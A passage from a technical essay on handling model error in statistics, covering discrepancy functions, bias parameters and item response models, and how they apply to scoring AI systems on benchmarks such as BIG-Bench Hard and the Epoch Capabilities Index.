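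They fitted the new model to the same data that had suggested it, so Berk and colleagues' objection applies, since the final standard errors don't account for the search for a model. Checks also raise false alarms. An analyst who runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level on a correct model has a 64% chance of at least one failure, and she may then change the model to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

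If a model is true and an analyst keeps only the datasets that pass a check, she discards the 5% that look most unusual, and the remaining datasets no longer follow the model exactly. Christian Hennig calls this the goodness-of-fit paradox in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of responses to Mayo's book. Mayo answers that a check can use a part of the data that has no bearing on the main question. For example, if the 200 easy attempts are independent and share a common failure rate, the total of 12 failures contains all the information about that rate. An analyst can therefore use the spread of failures across the ten tasks to test independence without distorting her estimate of the rate.

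Statisticians have also studied how well it works to test an assumption first and then choose the analysis based on the result. In *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, Hennig (2020) calls the findings mixed and notes that surprisingly many researchers advise against the practice. He suspects the available tests are to blame, because most are designed to detect departures that are mathematically convenient or very general, and few are designed to detect those that would mislead the main analysis.

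New data avoid most of these problems. An evaluator who adds a reliability ceiling because of the 12 failures can test it with another 200 attempts, preferably on easy tasks that the system has not seen. She should expect about 12 more failures if the slips are general, and about one if they came from a single faulty task. Repeating the original tasks would not separate the two explanations, because the system would fail the faulty task again.

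### Reserving probability for an unlisted model

A Bayesian could try to avoid the problem of the wrong set of hypotheses by adding an entry for whatever she has not thought of. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this in a discussion published in 1962. *G.A. Barnard*, a post on Mayo's blog, reproduces the exchange. Barnard objected that probabilities must add up to one over all possible hypotheses, and nobody can list them all. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else" and give it a small probability.

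Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads if "something else" is true, which the analyst needs in order to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that, for the 200 easy attempts, she gives the 99.5% model a prior probability of 99% and "something else" 1%. Under the model, the probability of exactly 12 failures is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If "something else" means an unknown failure rate, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability of 12 failures under it is 1 in 201, and the model's posterior probability falls to about 1 in 86,000. If she instead decides that the probability of this result under "something else" is one in a trillion, the model's posterior probability is more than 99.99%. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probability she made up for "something else".

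Dennis Lindley thought the objection was a distraction. He said that all probabilities are conditional, so the analyst reports what follows if no new hypothesis turns up, and adds one when someone thinks of it. Barnard answered that two such probabilities are not comparable if they are conditional on different lists of hypotheses. His point applies to the four trajectories fitted to METR's data. A forecast that averages over the quadratic and the power law is conditional on one of those two being right. Another analyst with a different list could report the same date with the same confidence, but that forecast would have a different meaning.

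Gelman and Shalizi side with Barnard on the practical question. They think a catch-all hypothesis is more than a small technical fix, because it can change the posterior substantially even when its likelihood can be calculated. They prefer to test the listed model directly against the data, which doesn't require an alternative model. For example, physicists around 1900 knew from several anomalies, such as Mercury's orbit, that Newtonian physics had problems, years before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

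## Adding a term for what the model leaves out

After a failed check, the analyst may not know how to build a better model, or may not have time. She can keep the imperfect model and add a discrepancy function, which she estimates from the same data as the model's parameters. This corrects predictions quite well within the range of the data, but it is much less effective at correcting estimates of the parameters, such as a time horizon or an ability score.

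### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

The standard version comes from Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. One of their examples was a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Siberia, for which they combined a simulator with measurements from the site. Their model for an observation z, taken at input x, is

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The simulator's output f depends on x, which the analyst controls or records, and on θ, the parameters she wants to estimate. The discrepancy function δ is the gap between reality and the simulator when θ has its true value, and ε is random noise. The original version, as given in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026), also multiplies f by an unknown factor, but O'Hagan's later examples omit it.

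*Bayesian inference* (2024) points out that if an analyst repeats a measurement at the same x, the noise changes but the discrepancy stays the same. Averaging many repeats therefore removes only the noise. In METR's success curve, x would be the length of a task and δ a smooth departure from the logistic curve at each length. An analyst would add δ to the log-odds to keep the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

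Kennedy and O'Hagan give δ a Gaussian-process prior, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. In a Gaussian process, the heights of the curve at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses a mean, usually zero everywhere, and a rule for how the heights at two points vary together. A common rule is

Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here τ is the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ is the distance over which it changes. With ℓ = 1, a curve's heights at points one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three units. Curves drawn from this prior vary smoothly around zero. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two reasons for the choice. The curves can be as smooth as the analyst thinks reality is, and the calculations take fairly little computing time.

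To fit the model, the analyst picks a trial value of θ and subtracts the simulator's output from the observations. If that value is right, the remainder is discrepancy plus noise, which has a joint normal distribution with covariance K + σ²I, where K comes from the rule above and σ² is the noise variance. This gives her a likelihood for θ, which she combines with a prior. The same normal distribution lets her estimate δ at inputs where she has no data. Far from the data the correlations vanish, so the estimated discrepancy returns to zero and its uncertainty returns to τ.

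### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) tested the method on a problem small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the simulator is a straight line through the origin, y = βx. The parameter β is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows the curve

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

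At an effort of 1, the real output is about 5% below the ideal line, and at an effort of 4 it is 17% below. The parameter still has a physical meaning, because 0.65 is the slope of the real curve at zero effort.

The table, from O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β without a discrepancy function, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
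|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The bottom row gives the pseudo-true values, which differ for each range of effort. With 91 observations at efforts of 2 to 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the truth. The fitted line also mispredicts the machine's output. With unlimited data up to an effort of 4, it predicts 0.85 at an effort of 1.5, where the real output is 0.91, and 3.39 at an effort of 6, where the real output is 3.00.

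In O'Hagan's second example, a model with two parameters describes an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools with it. As the data cover a longer period, the estimated cooling parameter moves from 0.159 to 0.401, closer to its true value of 0.413, but the estimated heating rate moves from 10.57 to 12.77, further from its true value of 10. Collecting data over a wider range can therefore improve the estimate of one parameter in a wrong model while making another worse.

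Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy function to the simple machine, with a zero-mean Gaussian-process prior that contained no information about friction. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 became correct and improved with more data. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer tightened around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed 0.65. At an effort of 6, outside the range of the data, the prediction was acceptable, but more observations did not improve it, and predictions got worse at higher efforts.

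### How the parameter and the correction compete

Within the range of the data, the analyst can learn the sum of the line and the discrepancy as precisely as she likes. But she can split this sum in endless ways, because for any β there is a discrepancy function that makes up the difference. Here are three splits that all reproduce the real machine exactly:

| β | Discrepancy at effort 1 | At effort 2 | At effort 4 |
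|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (true) | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| 0.565 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.50 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 |

No observation at any effort can distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the priors. A zero-mean Gaussian process usually gives more probability to small discrepancies than to large ones. Here the true value of β needs the largest discrepancy in the table, while 0.565, the best fit without any correction, needs one of the smallest. The vague prior led to the wrong answer roughly because it made a steady loss of work less plausible than small errors in both directions.

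Wilkinson and Lanyon's rule of thumb is that a discrepancy function can correct a simulator's predictions but is much less likely to correct its parameters. The rule applies only to interpolation, because far beyond the data the estimated discrepancy fades to zero and the forecast is just the simulator's. At an effort of 20, the real machine produces 6.5, the line with a slope of 0.565 predicts 11.3, and the line with the true slope predicts 13. Knowing the true parameter makes this forecast worse because the analyst still doesn't know the discrepancy at that effort.

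### Using knowledge of the system

In their last version, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan put what an engineer would know into the prior. At zero effort there is no friction loss, so δ(0) = 0. The machine reaches its theoretical efficiency as effort approaches zero, so the slope of δ is zero there. The loss grows with effort, so they required δ to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this prior they recovered the true value of β.

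The condition on the slope does the most to determine β. The real curve's slope at zero is β plus the slope of δ, so if the slope of δ is zero there, β must be 0.65. This rules out the split with β = 0.565 in the table above, because its discrepancy has a slope of +0.085 at zero. None of the conditions concerns efforts above 1.5, so they do little to restrict the discrepancy at an effort of 20. O'Hagan says that extrapolation requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data as well as within it, which he calls seriously challenging.

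Sometimes a single number is enough. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, prove that, under a mild condition, one parameter becomes identifiable if the analyst fixes the average discrepancy in advance. For the simple machine over efforts from 0 to 4, the average output is 1.149 and the average effort is 2, so an assumed average discrepancy of c gives

β = (1.149 − c) / 2

The correct c is −0.151, which gives an estimate of 0.65 for β. Without any information about c, Li and Xiong would set it to zero, and the estimate would be 0.575. Every error of 0.1 in c shifts β by 0.05, and the analyst could not detect the error with any amount of data. Li and Xiong also suggest assuming an average discrepancy of zero only where the simulator is known to be close to reality. If the analyst does this for efforts below 0.5, the estimate is 0.639.

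The 2026 paper extends this approach with a further term for curvature. It applies the method to mirrors used in making computer chips and reports accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the fitted data. But the analyst must still fix the value of the average discrepancy over chosen input ranges.

### Separate data, staged fits and cuts

Independent calibration data can supply information that the main data lack. Suppose the engineer runs some separate trials at very low effort, where friction hardly matters, and estimates β as 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02. The main data, fitted without a discrepancy function, give 0.565 with a standard error of 0.005. If she combines the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, the main data get 94% of the weight and the result is 0.570 with a standard error of 0.005. The smaller dataset has little effect on the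 combined estimate, even though it is closer to the truth.

Cutting feedback prevents this. Call the low-effort trials A and the main data B. An ordinary Bayesian analysis uses both datasets to estimate β and then estimates the discrepancy given β:

p(β | A, B) × p(δ | β, B)

With a cut, she replaces the first factor:

p(β | A) × p(δ | β, B)

Now β stays at 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02, and its uncertainty carries over into the estimate of the discrepancy δ. The main data affect only δ. Fei Liu, Susie Bayarri and James Berger described this approach in 2009 as modularization. It assumes that the analyst knows which part of the model to trust, and that β is the same in both sets of trials. If the low-effort trials were the faulty ones, the cut would keep β at the wrong value, and the main data could not correct it.

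Fitting in stages is a cruder version. The analyst estimates the parameter first, fixes it at that value, and fits the discrepancy function to the residuals. This is quick and stops a flexible correction from absorbing effects that the simulator could have explained. But the fixed value depends on which data she uses in the first stage. β is about 0.565 if she uses all the data up to an effort of 4, and about 0.605 if she uses only efforts up to 2. Staging helps estimate the parameter only if the discrepancy is small in the first-stage data. She also understates the uncertainty if she treats the fixed value as exact.

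AI evaluators have similar options. For example, they can have people relabel a sample of an automated judge's verdicts, which provides independent calibration data for the judge's error rates.

### Making the correction orthogonal

Matthew Plumlee proposed a mathematical restriction in 2017. He allows only discrepancy functions that are orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes when the parameter changes. The output of the simple machine's simulator is βx, so the gradient is x, and the condition is

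∫ x δ(x) dx = 0

The only value of β that satisfies this condition is ∫ x ζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx, which is 0.565 for efforts up to 4. So β is now identifiable, but its value is the pseudo-true one from O'Hagan's table. L2 calibration, a related method, defines the parameter as the value that minimises the squared distance between the simulator and reality, which also gives 0.565 here. Li and Xiong note that this value need not be the true physical one when the simulator is imperfect.

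In the two-type example, s averaged zero over the even mix, so the correction c·s was also orthogonal, and adding it left p at 0.60. If the analyst had coded type A as 1 and type B as 0, instead of +1 and −1, the model would have fitted equally well, but p would have been 0.30, the success rate on type B. Choosing an orthogonal correction therefore means deciding what the parameter represents. Such a correction suits an evaluator who wants the average over the conditions she tested, but an engineer can't use it to find how efficient the machine is without friction.

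A common constraint on data from several sources has the same limitation. Pernot and Cailliez (2017), in *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models handling data inconsistency*, fit molecular models to viscosity measurements from different experiments. One method gives each series of measurements its own shift, and the analyst can require the shifts to sum to zero. This separates the shifts from the physical parameters if the series' errors cancel out. If the errors all have the same sign, their shared part goes into the parameter estimates.

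### Widening the noise instead

All these methods give the model's error its own term, which makes them explicit treatments in the terminology of *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025). An implicit treatment leaves the model unchanged and increases the uncertainty to cover the error. For instance, weather forecasters add random disturbances to each step of a forecast. If the disturbances are too small, the forecasts are overconfident, and if they are too large, the forecasts make too little use of the physics.

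The simplest implicit treatment is to assume noisier observations. For the simple machine, this doesn't change the estimate of β, because the best line through the points doesn't depend on the size of the noise. With 91 observations at efforts up to 4, an analyst who quadrupled the assumed noise would get a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.67, which includes the truth. With 9,100 observations, the interval would shrink to about 0.56 to 0.57, which excludes it. Independent errors average out as data accumulate, so assuming more of this noise helps only while the dataset is small.

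In the Kennedy–O'Hagan likelihood, the discrepancy function adds a covariance K to the independent noise covariance σ²I, so it can be described as noise that neighbouring observations share. If K has no correlations, it only widens the noise. Smyl describes an intermediate method, the Bayesian approximation error technique, for when an analyst replaces an accurate simulator with a faster one. The analyst runs both on a set of examples, estimates the mean and covariance of the difference, and adds these to the noise model. Engineers have used the technique to build images of the inside of a body or object from electrical measurements, with coarser grids than they would otherwise need. But it requires a more accurate simulator, and the corrected noise covers only the difference between the two simulators.

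An analyst who estimates the extra noise correctly can still leave it out of her predictions. Pernot and Cailliez warn that a single noise term mixes measurement error with model error. If she predicts new values using only the uncertainty in the parameters, her intervals shrink towards zero width as data accumulate, even though the model's error hasn't changed.

Some researchers avoid this by inflating the uncertainty in the parameters until the predictions are wide enough on average. The inflated uncertainty can then be carried into predictions of other quantities, whereas a correction to one output applies only to that output. But the predictions can be too wide in some places and too narrow in others. For the simple machine, uncertainty in β produces a band that widens in proportion to effort. The line with β = 0.565 is off by 0.05 at an effort of 1 and by almost nothing at an effort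 of 3, yet the band is three times as wide at 3.

### Bias parameters in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often work with errors that their data can't reveal. Suppose a study finds that workers exposed to a chemical have 1.5 times the usual risk of a disease, but nobody recorded who smoked. If 60% of the exposed workers and 40% of the others smoke, and smoking triples the risk, smoking alone would produce a ratio of

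(1 + 0.6 × 2) / (1 + 0.4 × 2) = 1.22

Dividing 1.5 by 1.22 leaves a ratio of 1.23 for the chemical itself. The two smoking rates and the tripled risk are bias parameters, numbers that describe a suspected bias but aren't determined by the study's data. An epidemiologist can take their values from other studies or give each a prior. In a Monte Carlo version, she draws values from the priors many times, corrects the result each time, adds sampling error, and reports the spread of the results.

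Sander Greenland argued for such models in a 2005 paper on multiple-bias modelling. He accepted that their results depend on priors that the data can't check, but pointed out that the results of a conventional analysis do too. Leaving a bias out is the same as using a prior that puts all its probability on a bias of exactly zero, and few people would defend that prior if they had to write it down. Greenland applied the approach to a pooled analysis of studies of household magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia. He concluded that further conventional studies had been adding less and less information, because sampling error was no longer the main source of uncertainty.

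Paul Gustafson, also in 2005, questioned the usual advice to simplify a model until all its parameters are identifiable. An analyst can do this by fixing a bias parameter, but if she fixes it at the wrong value, her estimate converges on the wrong answer. If she instead gives the parameter a prior, even a crude one, the posterior stays spread over all the combinations of parameter values that fit the data equally well, weighted by the prior, even with unlimited data. Whether this improves on a wrong fixed value depends on how well she chose the prior.

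### A score of 70 with an unknown bias

Suppose an AI system scores 70 on a benchmark, with a standard error of 1. The evaluator suspects that the test is biased but doesn't know in which direction. She writes

score = true score + bias + noise

and gives the bias a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. With a flat prior on the true score, the two sources of uncertainty combine to a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1. The table compares this analysis with some alternatives.

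| Standard error | Prior on the bias | 95% interval for the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (bias left out) | 68.0 to 72.0 |
| 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 60.0 to 80.0 |
| 0.1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 60.2 to 79.8 |
| 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 2.5 | 64.7 to 75.3 |
| 1 | Mean 5, standard deviation 5 | 55.0 to 75.0 |

A hundred times more data reduces the standard error to 0.1 but narrows the interval by only 2%. Halving the uncertainty about the bias narrows it by almost half. The centre of the interval depends on the prior mean of the bias. If the evaluator expects the test to overstate the system's ability by 5 points, the centre moves from 70 to 65, and she cannot use the test results to check whether that expectation is wrong.

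If biases vary between tests with a standard deviation of 5, the interval of 68 to 72 would contain the true score only about 30% of the time. With a hundred times more data, the corresponding interval would contain it about 3% of the time.

A second source of information changes this. Suppose another test, which doesn't share the bias, gives 60 with a standard error of 3. The two results differ by 10 points, and most of that difference is attributed to the bias because it is the least certain component. The estimate of the bias moves from 0 to 7.1, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.7. The 95% interval for the true score becomes 57.5 to 67.6. A hard limit on the true score also gives a little information about the bias. If a system scores 97 and no true score can exceed 100, the bias can't be much below −3. Ignoring the noise, this raises the mean estimate of the bias from 0 to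 2.3 and lowers that of the true score from 97 to 94.7.

Comparisons between systems depend on whether the bias is shared. Suppose a second system scores 67, also with a standard error of 1. If the test raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, the bias cancels, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.8 points. If each system has an independent bias, perhaps because one developer trained on similar questions and the other didn't, the interval is −11 to 17 points.

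## Correction terms in benchmark ability scores

In the last example, each system had one unknown bias on a whole test. Benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, so an analyst can also use the pattern of right and wrong answers to look for biases. She usually starts with an item response model, like the one in the reanalysis of METR's data. Psychologists developed these models for testing people.

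### One number for ability

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, is

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

where θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A system one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a system one unit below has a 27% chance. The reanalysis used the two-parameter model, a(θ − b), where a is the question's discrimination. With a = 2, being one unit above the difficulty gives an 88% chance, and with a = 0.5 it gives 62%.

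If the question parameters are known, a system's estimated ability in the one-parameter model depends only on how many questions it answered correctly. Similarly, METR's horizons depend only on the weighted score when all systems share a slope. The two-parameter model gives more weight to questions that better separate strong systems from weak ones.

Both models assume that a system with a higher ability score, θ, has a higher chance of success on every question. Real results often contradict this. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems built on Llama 3 70B that differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction about three objects, so no pair of ability scores can reproduce both differences.

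### Guessing, faulty questions and related questions

A system that knows nothing still answers about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. The two-parameter model predicts that its success rate falls towards zero on hard questions, so lucky guesses distort the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor c for guessing, and the four-parameter model also adds a ceiling d:

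p = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

This is the psychophysics formula from earlier, with the guessing rate as c and one minus the lapse rate as d. But here each question has its own floor and ceiling.

A very low ceiling can indicate a faulty question. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 AI systems on nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0. If d = 0 fits better, more able systems are less likely to choose the official answer. One question flagged this way was about business etiquette in Japan, and its official answer claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

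Excluding ambiguous questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. However, GPT-5.4 classified labels as wrong by combining the judgements of several strong AI systems. A hard question that strong systems consistently get wrong could therefore look mislabelled on both measures. Faulty questions can also raise a system's score. One reward model, a system that grades other systems' answers, matched 78% of the suspected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar systems. Land and Bikel suggest it may have trained on benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

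Item response models usually also assume that a system's answers are independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account. Suppose a benchmark has 250 questions, ten on each of 25 passages. If the residuals for questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the benchmark is only as informative about ability as 68 independent questions, and the usual standard error is about half as large as it should be.

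The systems can be related too, because developers often fine-tune many versions of the same base model. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use a sandwich formula that allows for dependence among one system's answers, but they warn that it doesn't cover dependence between related systems.

### Questions that favour some respondents

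A question has differential item functioning if respondents of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on which group they belong to. A maths question about cricket might favour pupils who play cricket over pupils who are equally good at maths but don't play.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for this in translated benchmarks. They gave about 100 language models, all below 20 billion parameters, the same questions in several languages. The groups here are the language versions of the test. Making every Swahili question one unit harder has the same effect as lowering every model's ability in Swahili by one unit, so to compare difficulties between languages, they needed some questions whose difficulty they could assume had not shifted. They chose the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking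 varied least between languages.

Relative to English, 48% of the tested maths questions and 32% of the general-knowledge questions shifted significantly in difficulty. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a system whose ability matched the question's difficulty. Systems may therefore rank differently on the same questions in English and Swahili, even after allowing for Swahili being harder overall.

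Extra parameters did not solve this. The three-parameter model usually fitted each language's results best. But when Dhar and colleagues used it to choose the more informative half of the general-knowledge questions, the ranking of new systems on that half had a median correlation of only 0.69 with their ranking on the full set in the same language, about what a random half would give. The half chosen with the one-parameter model reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly.

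### A map of systems and questions

The usual analysis of differential item functioning requires the analyst to name the groups in advance. Luo and colleagues instead let the data show which systems do unexpectedly well on which questions. They used results for 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks such as following directions and counting objects. Their model adds a distance term to the Rasch model:

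log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − distance

Here β is the question's easiness, equal to −b. The fit places every system and every question on a two-dimensional map, and the farther a system is from a question, the lower its log-odds of answering correctly. Suppose two systems have the same θ, but one is 1 unit from a question and the other is 3 units away. If the closer system has a 73% chance of answering correctly, the other has a 27% chance. On a question near the second system, that system can have the higher chance.

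The fit used only the records of right and wrong answers. When Luo and colleagues coloured the questions by their correct answers, many questions with the same answer were grouped together. The directions task is to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Its 145 "No" questions were in one part of the map and its 105 "Yes" questions were in another.

To measure this clustering, they took each question's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many shared its correct answer. They rescaled the count so that 0 means no more matches than chance and 1 means that all the neighbours matched. The score was 0.96 for yes/no questions, 0.89 for true/false questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options.

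The cause is clear in a task about who is telling the truth. One system answered all 122 "Yes" questions correctly and none of the 128 "No" questions, and another did the reverse. Each scored about 50%, as it would by giving the same answer every time. A third system answered over 90% of each kind correctly.

### Adding answer effects

Luo and colleagues then added a correction term for each system and each correct answer:

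log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − distance + δ

A system with a positive δ for "Yes" does better than otherwise expected when the correct answer is "Yes". One version has 41 answer groups shared by all tasks, and another has 123 groups so that the effect of "Yes" can differ between tasks. In the refitted map, the clustering figure for yes/no questions fell from 0.96 to 0.37 with 41 groups and to 0.11 with 123.

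They calculated each system's score with and without its average answer effect. Excluding the effect moved systems by a median of 61 places out of 1,348 with 41 groups, and by 22 places with 123 groups. Some systems moved by several hundred places. The table shows two of these and one that hardly moved, all with 41 groups.

| System | Correct answers | Rank with answer effect | Same fit, effect excluded | Refitted without answer effects |
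|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi variant | 3,253 | 396 | 814 | 368 |
| DeepSeek variant | 3,239 | 344 | 97 | 539 |
| QwQ variant | 3,148 | 438 | 441 | 436 |

The last two columns both leave out the answer effect, but in different ways. The fourth column keeps every estimate fixed and changes only the scoring rule. The fifth uses a model fitted without an answer effect, so the abilities, difficulties and map positions have already absorbed some of the pattern. For the DeepSeek variant, excluding the effect from scoring while keeping the fitted estimates improves its rank by 247 places, while refitting without the effect lowers it by 195. An analyst who reports removing a term should therefore say whether she refitted the model.

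The size of the moves in the fourth column also depends on a convention. For any system, adding a constant to θ and subtracting it from every δ leaves all predictions unchanged, so the fit needs a rule to separate the two. Luo and colleagues required each system's effects to sum to zero across the answer groups, regardless of how many questions each group contains. Seventeen of the 41 groups are numerical answers in the counting task, so these answers get 41% of the weight in the sum although they cover only 4% of the questions. The DeepSeek variant's effects average +1.4 on counting questions and −2.2 on yes/no questions, so this rule probably raises its score.

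If they had instead required the effects to average zero across questions, the model would have made almost the same predictions, and excluding the average effect would not have changed any ranks. The small penalties they used to stabilise the fit would make a slight difference. The choice of coding mattered in the same way in the two-type example, where it moved p from 0.60 to 0.30. The contrast between "Yes" and "No" questions does not depend on this rule, so the evidence for answer effects is stronger than the evidence for any particular corrected ranking.

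The answer effects don't explain everything on the map. In a separate analysis of 100 systems, a model that already had effects for each task and answer predicted held-out answers better when the map was added. This was true in all ten overlapping splits of the data.

### Changing the answer format

Luo and colleagues also tested 18 open-weight systems on 2,399 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They scored each system in three formats, taking the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer. In the first, the prompt listed the options without letters, and they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the second, they added letters to the options but still compared the texts. In the third, they kept the second prompt but compared the probabilities of the letters.

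Questions with the same correct answer clustered more when the evaluator scored the answer letters than when it scored the answer texts. Without the weakest system, the clustering figure rose by 0.063 (interval 0.037 to 0.095). Showing the letters without scoring them had little effect. So some of the clustering comes from how the evaluator scores the answers, although scoring letters also changes the length of the text whose probability is measured.

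A preference for certain letters doesn't seem to be the main cause. With the letters reassigned but the options in the same order, systems chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. Because the order didn't change, this test can't separate a preference for a position from knowledge of the answer.

They then tested whether a correction term could undo the effect of the format. They fitted letter effects to the letter-scored results and ranked 17 of the systems with those effects removed. The correction lowered the ranking's correlation with the one obtained by changing the format to full option texts without letters, from 0.98 to 0.88. It moved nine systems further from their text-scored rank and one closer. Full-text scoring isn't a perfect standard either, because it tends to favour short options without an adjustment for length.

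### Artefact or part of performance

Whether to exclude an answer effect depends on what the score is for. Suppose a company wants a system to check documents for compliance, and nearly all of them comply. A system that answers "violation" too often will waste the staff's time, and a score that excludes this tendency will make the system look better than it is. If the company can remove the tendency by changing the prompt or raising the threshold for a warning, the corrected score may be a better guide. A researcher testing whether the system can follow directions also has reason to exclude its tendency to answer "Yes".

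The fitted effect can't show why a system does worse on questions whose correct answer is "No". The system might be biased toward answering "Yes", or routes that don't lead back to the start might be harder to follow. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by reversing the question and asking whether the steps end somewhere else. Errors caused by a bias toward "Yes" will move to the routes that do lead back, while errors caused by harder routes will stay where they were. Shuffling the options and asking for free-form answers would similarly test for position and format biases.

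The evaluator could also use evidence from outside the benchmark, checking which of the two scores better predicts performance on the work she cares about. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, where they added the length of a system's written reasoning to the model. The addition changed the ranking of systems on maths benchmarks, and they justified the change by showing better predictions on unseen questions and more consistent rankings between datasets. Luo and colleagues have no such outside measure for their rankings, and they recommend reporting the scores with and without the answer effect.

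### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst can apply the same models to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Few systems have taken all of them, so Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from systems that have taken several.

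The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the two-parameter model with each benchmark treated as one question:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (D = 145.4), but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates systems well only if their capability is close to its difficulty.

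Shifting or stretching the whole scale wouldn't change any prediction, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These two systems have no error bars, and the interval for every other system describes its position relative to them.

The index has no term for a system's particular strengths. If a system does unusually well on a coding benchmark, the model treats the surplus as noise, the amount of which varies by benchmark. This treats model error implicitly and assumes the errors are independent. But a system that is unusually good at coding will do better than expected on several coding benchmarks, so its interval is likely to be too narrow. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised systems may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* starts with the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the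 general fit, then estimates each system's capability from maths or software benchmarks alone.

### Evidence for a second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation. The first component explained about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The second was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Systems that scored highly on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

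Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The Claude pattern slightly supports the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its systems exceptional at maths.

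The strength of the first component also depends on which systems are in the data. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both grow with age, but the correlation is much weaker among children of the same age. Similarly, newer AI systems tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, but cautions that the range of systems tested affects such figures. The ECI also includes those benchmarks, which raises the correlations.

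Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three factors in language models' results and another that found only one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers and uses four skills, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI systems. A single difficulty scale can't represent that. One dimension may be enough to track how the best systems improve over several years, but it is a poor guide to which of two recent systems is better at a particular job.

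### Whether the acceleration is partly in the scale

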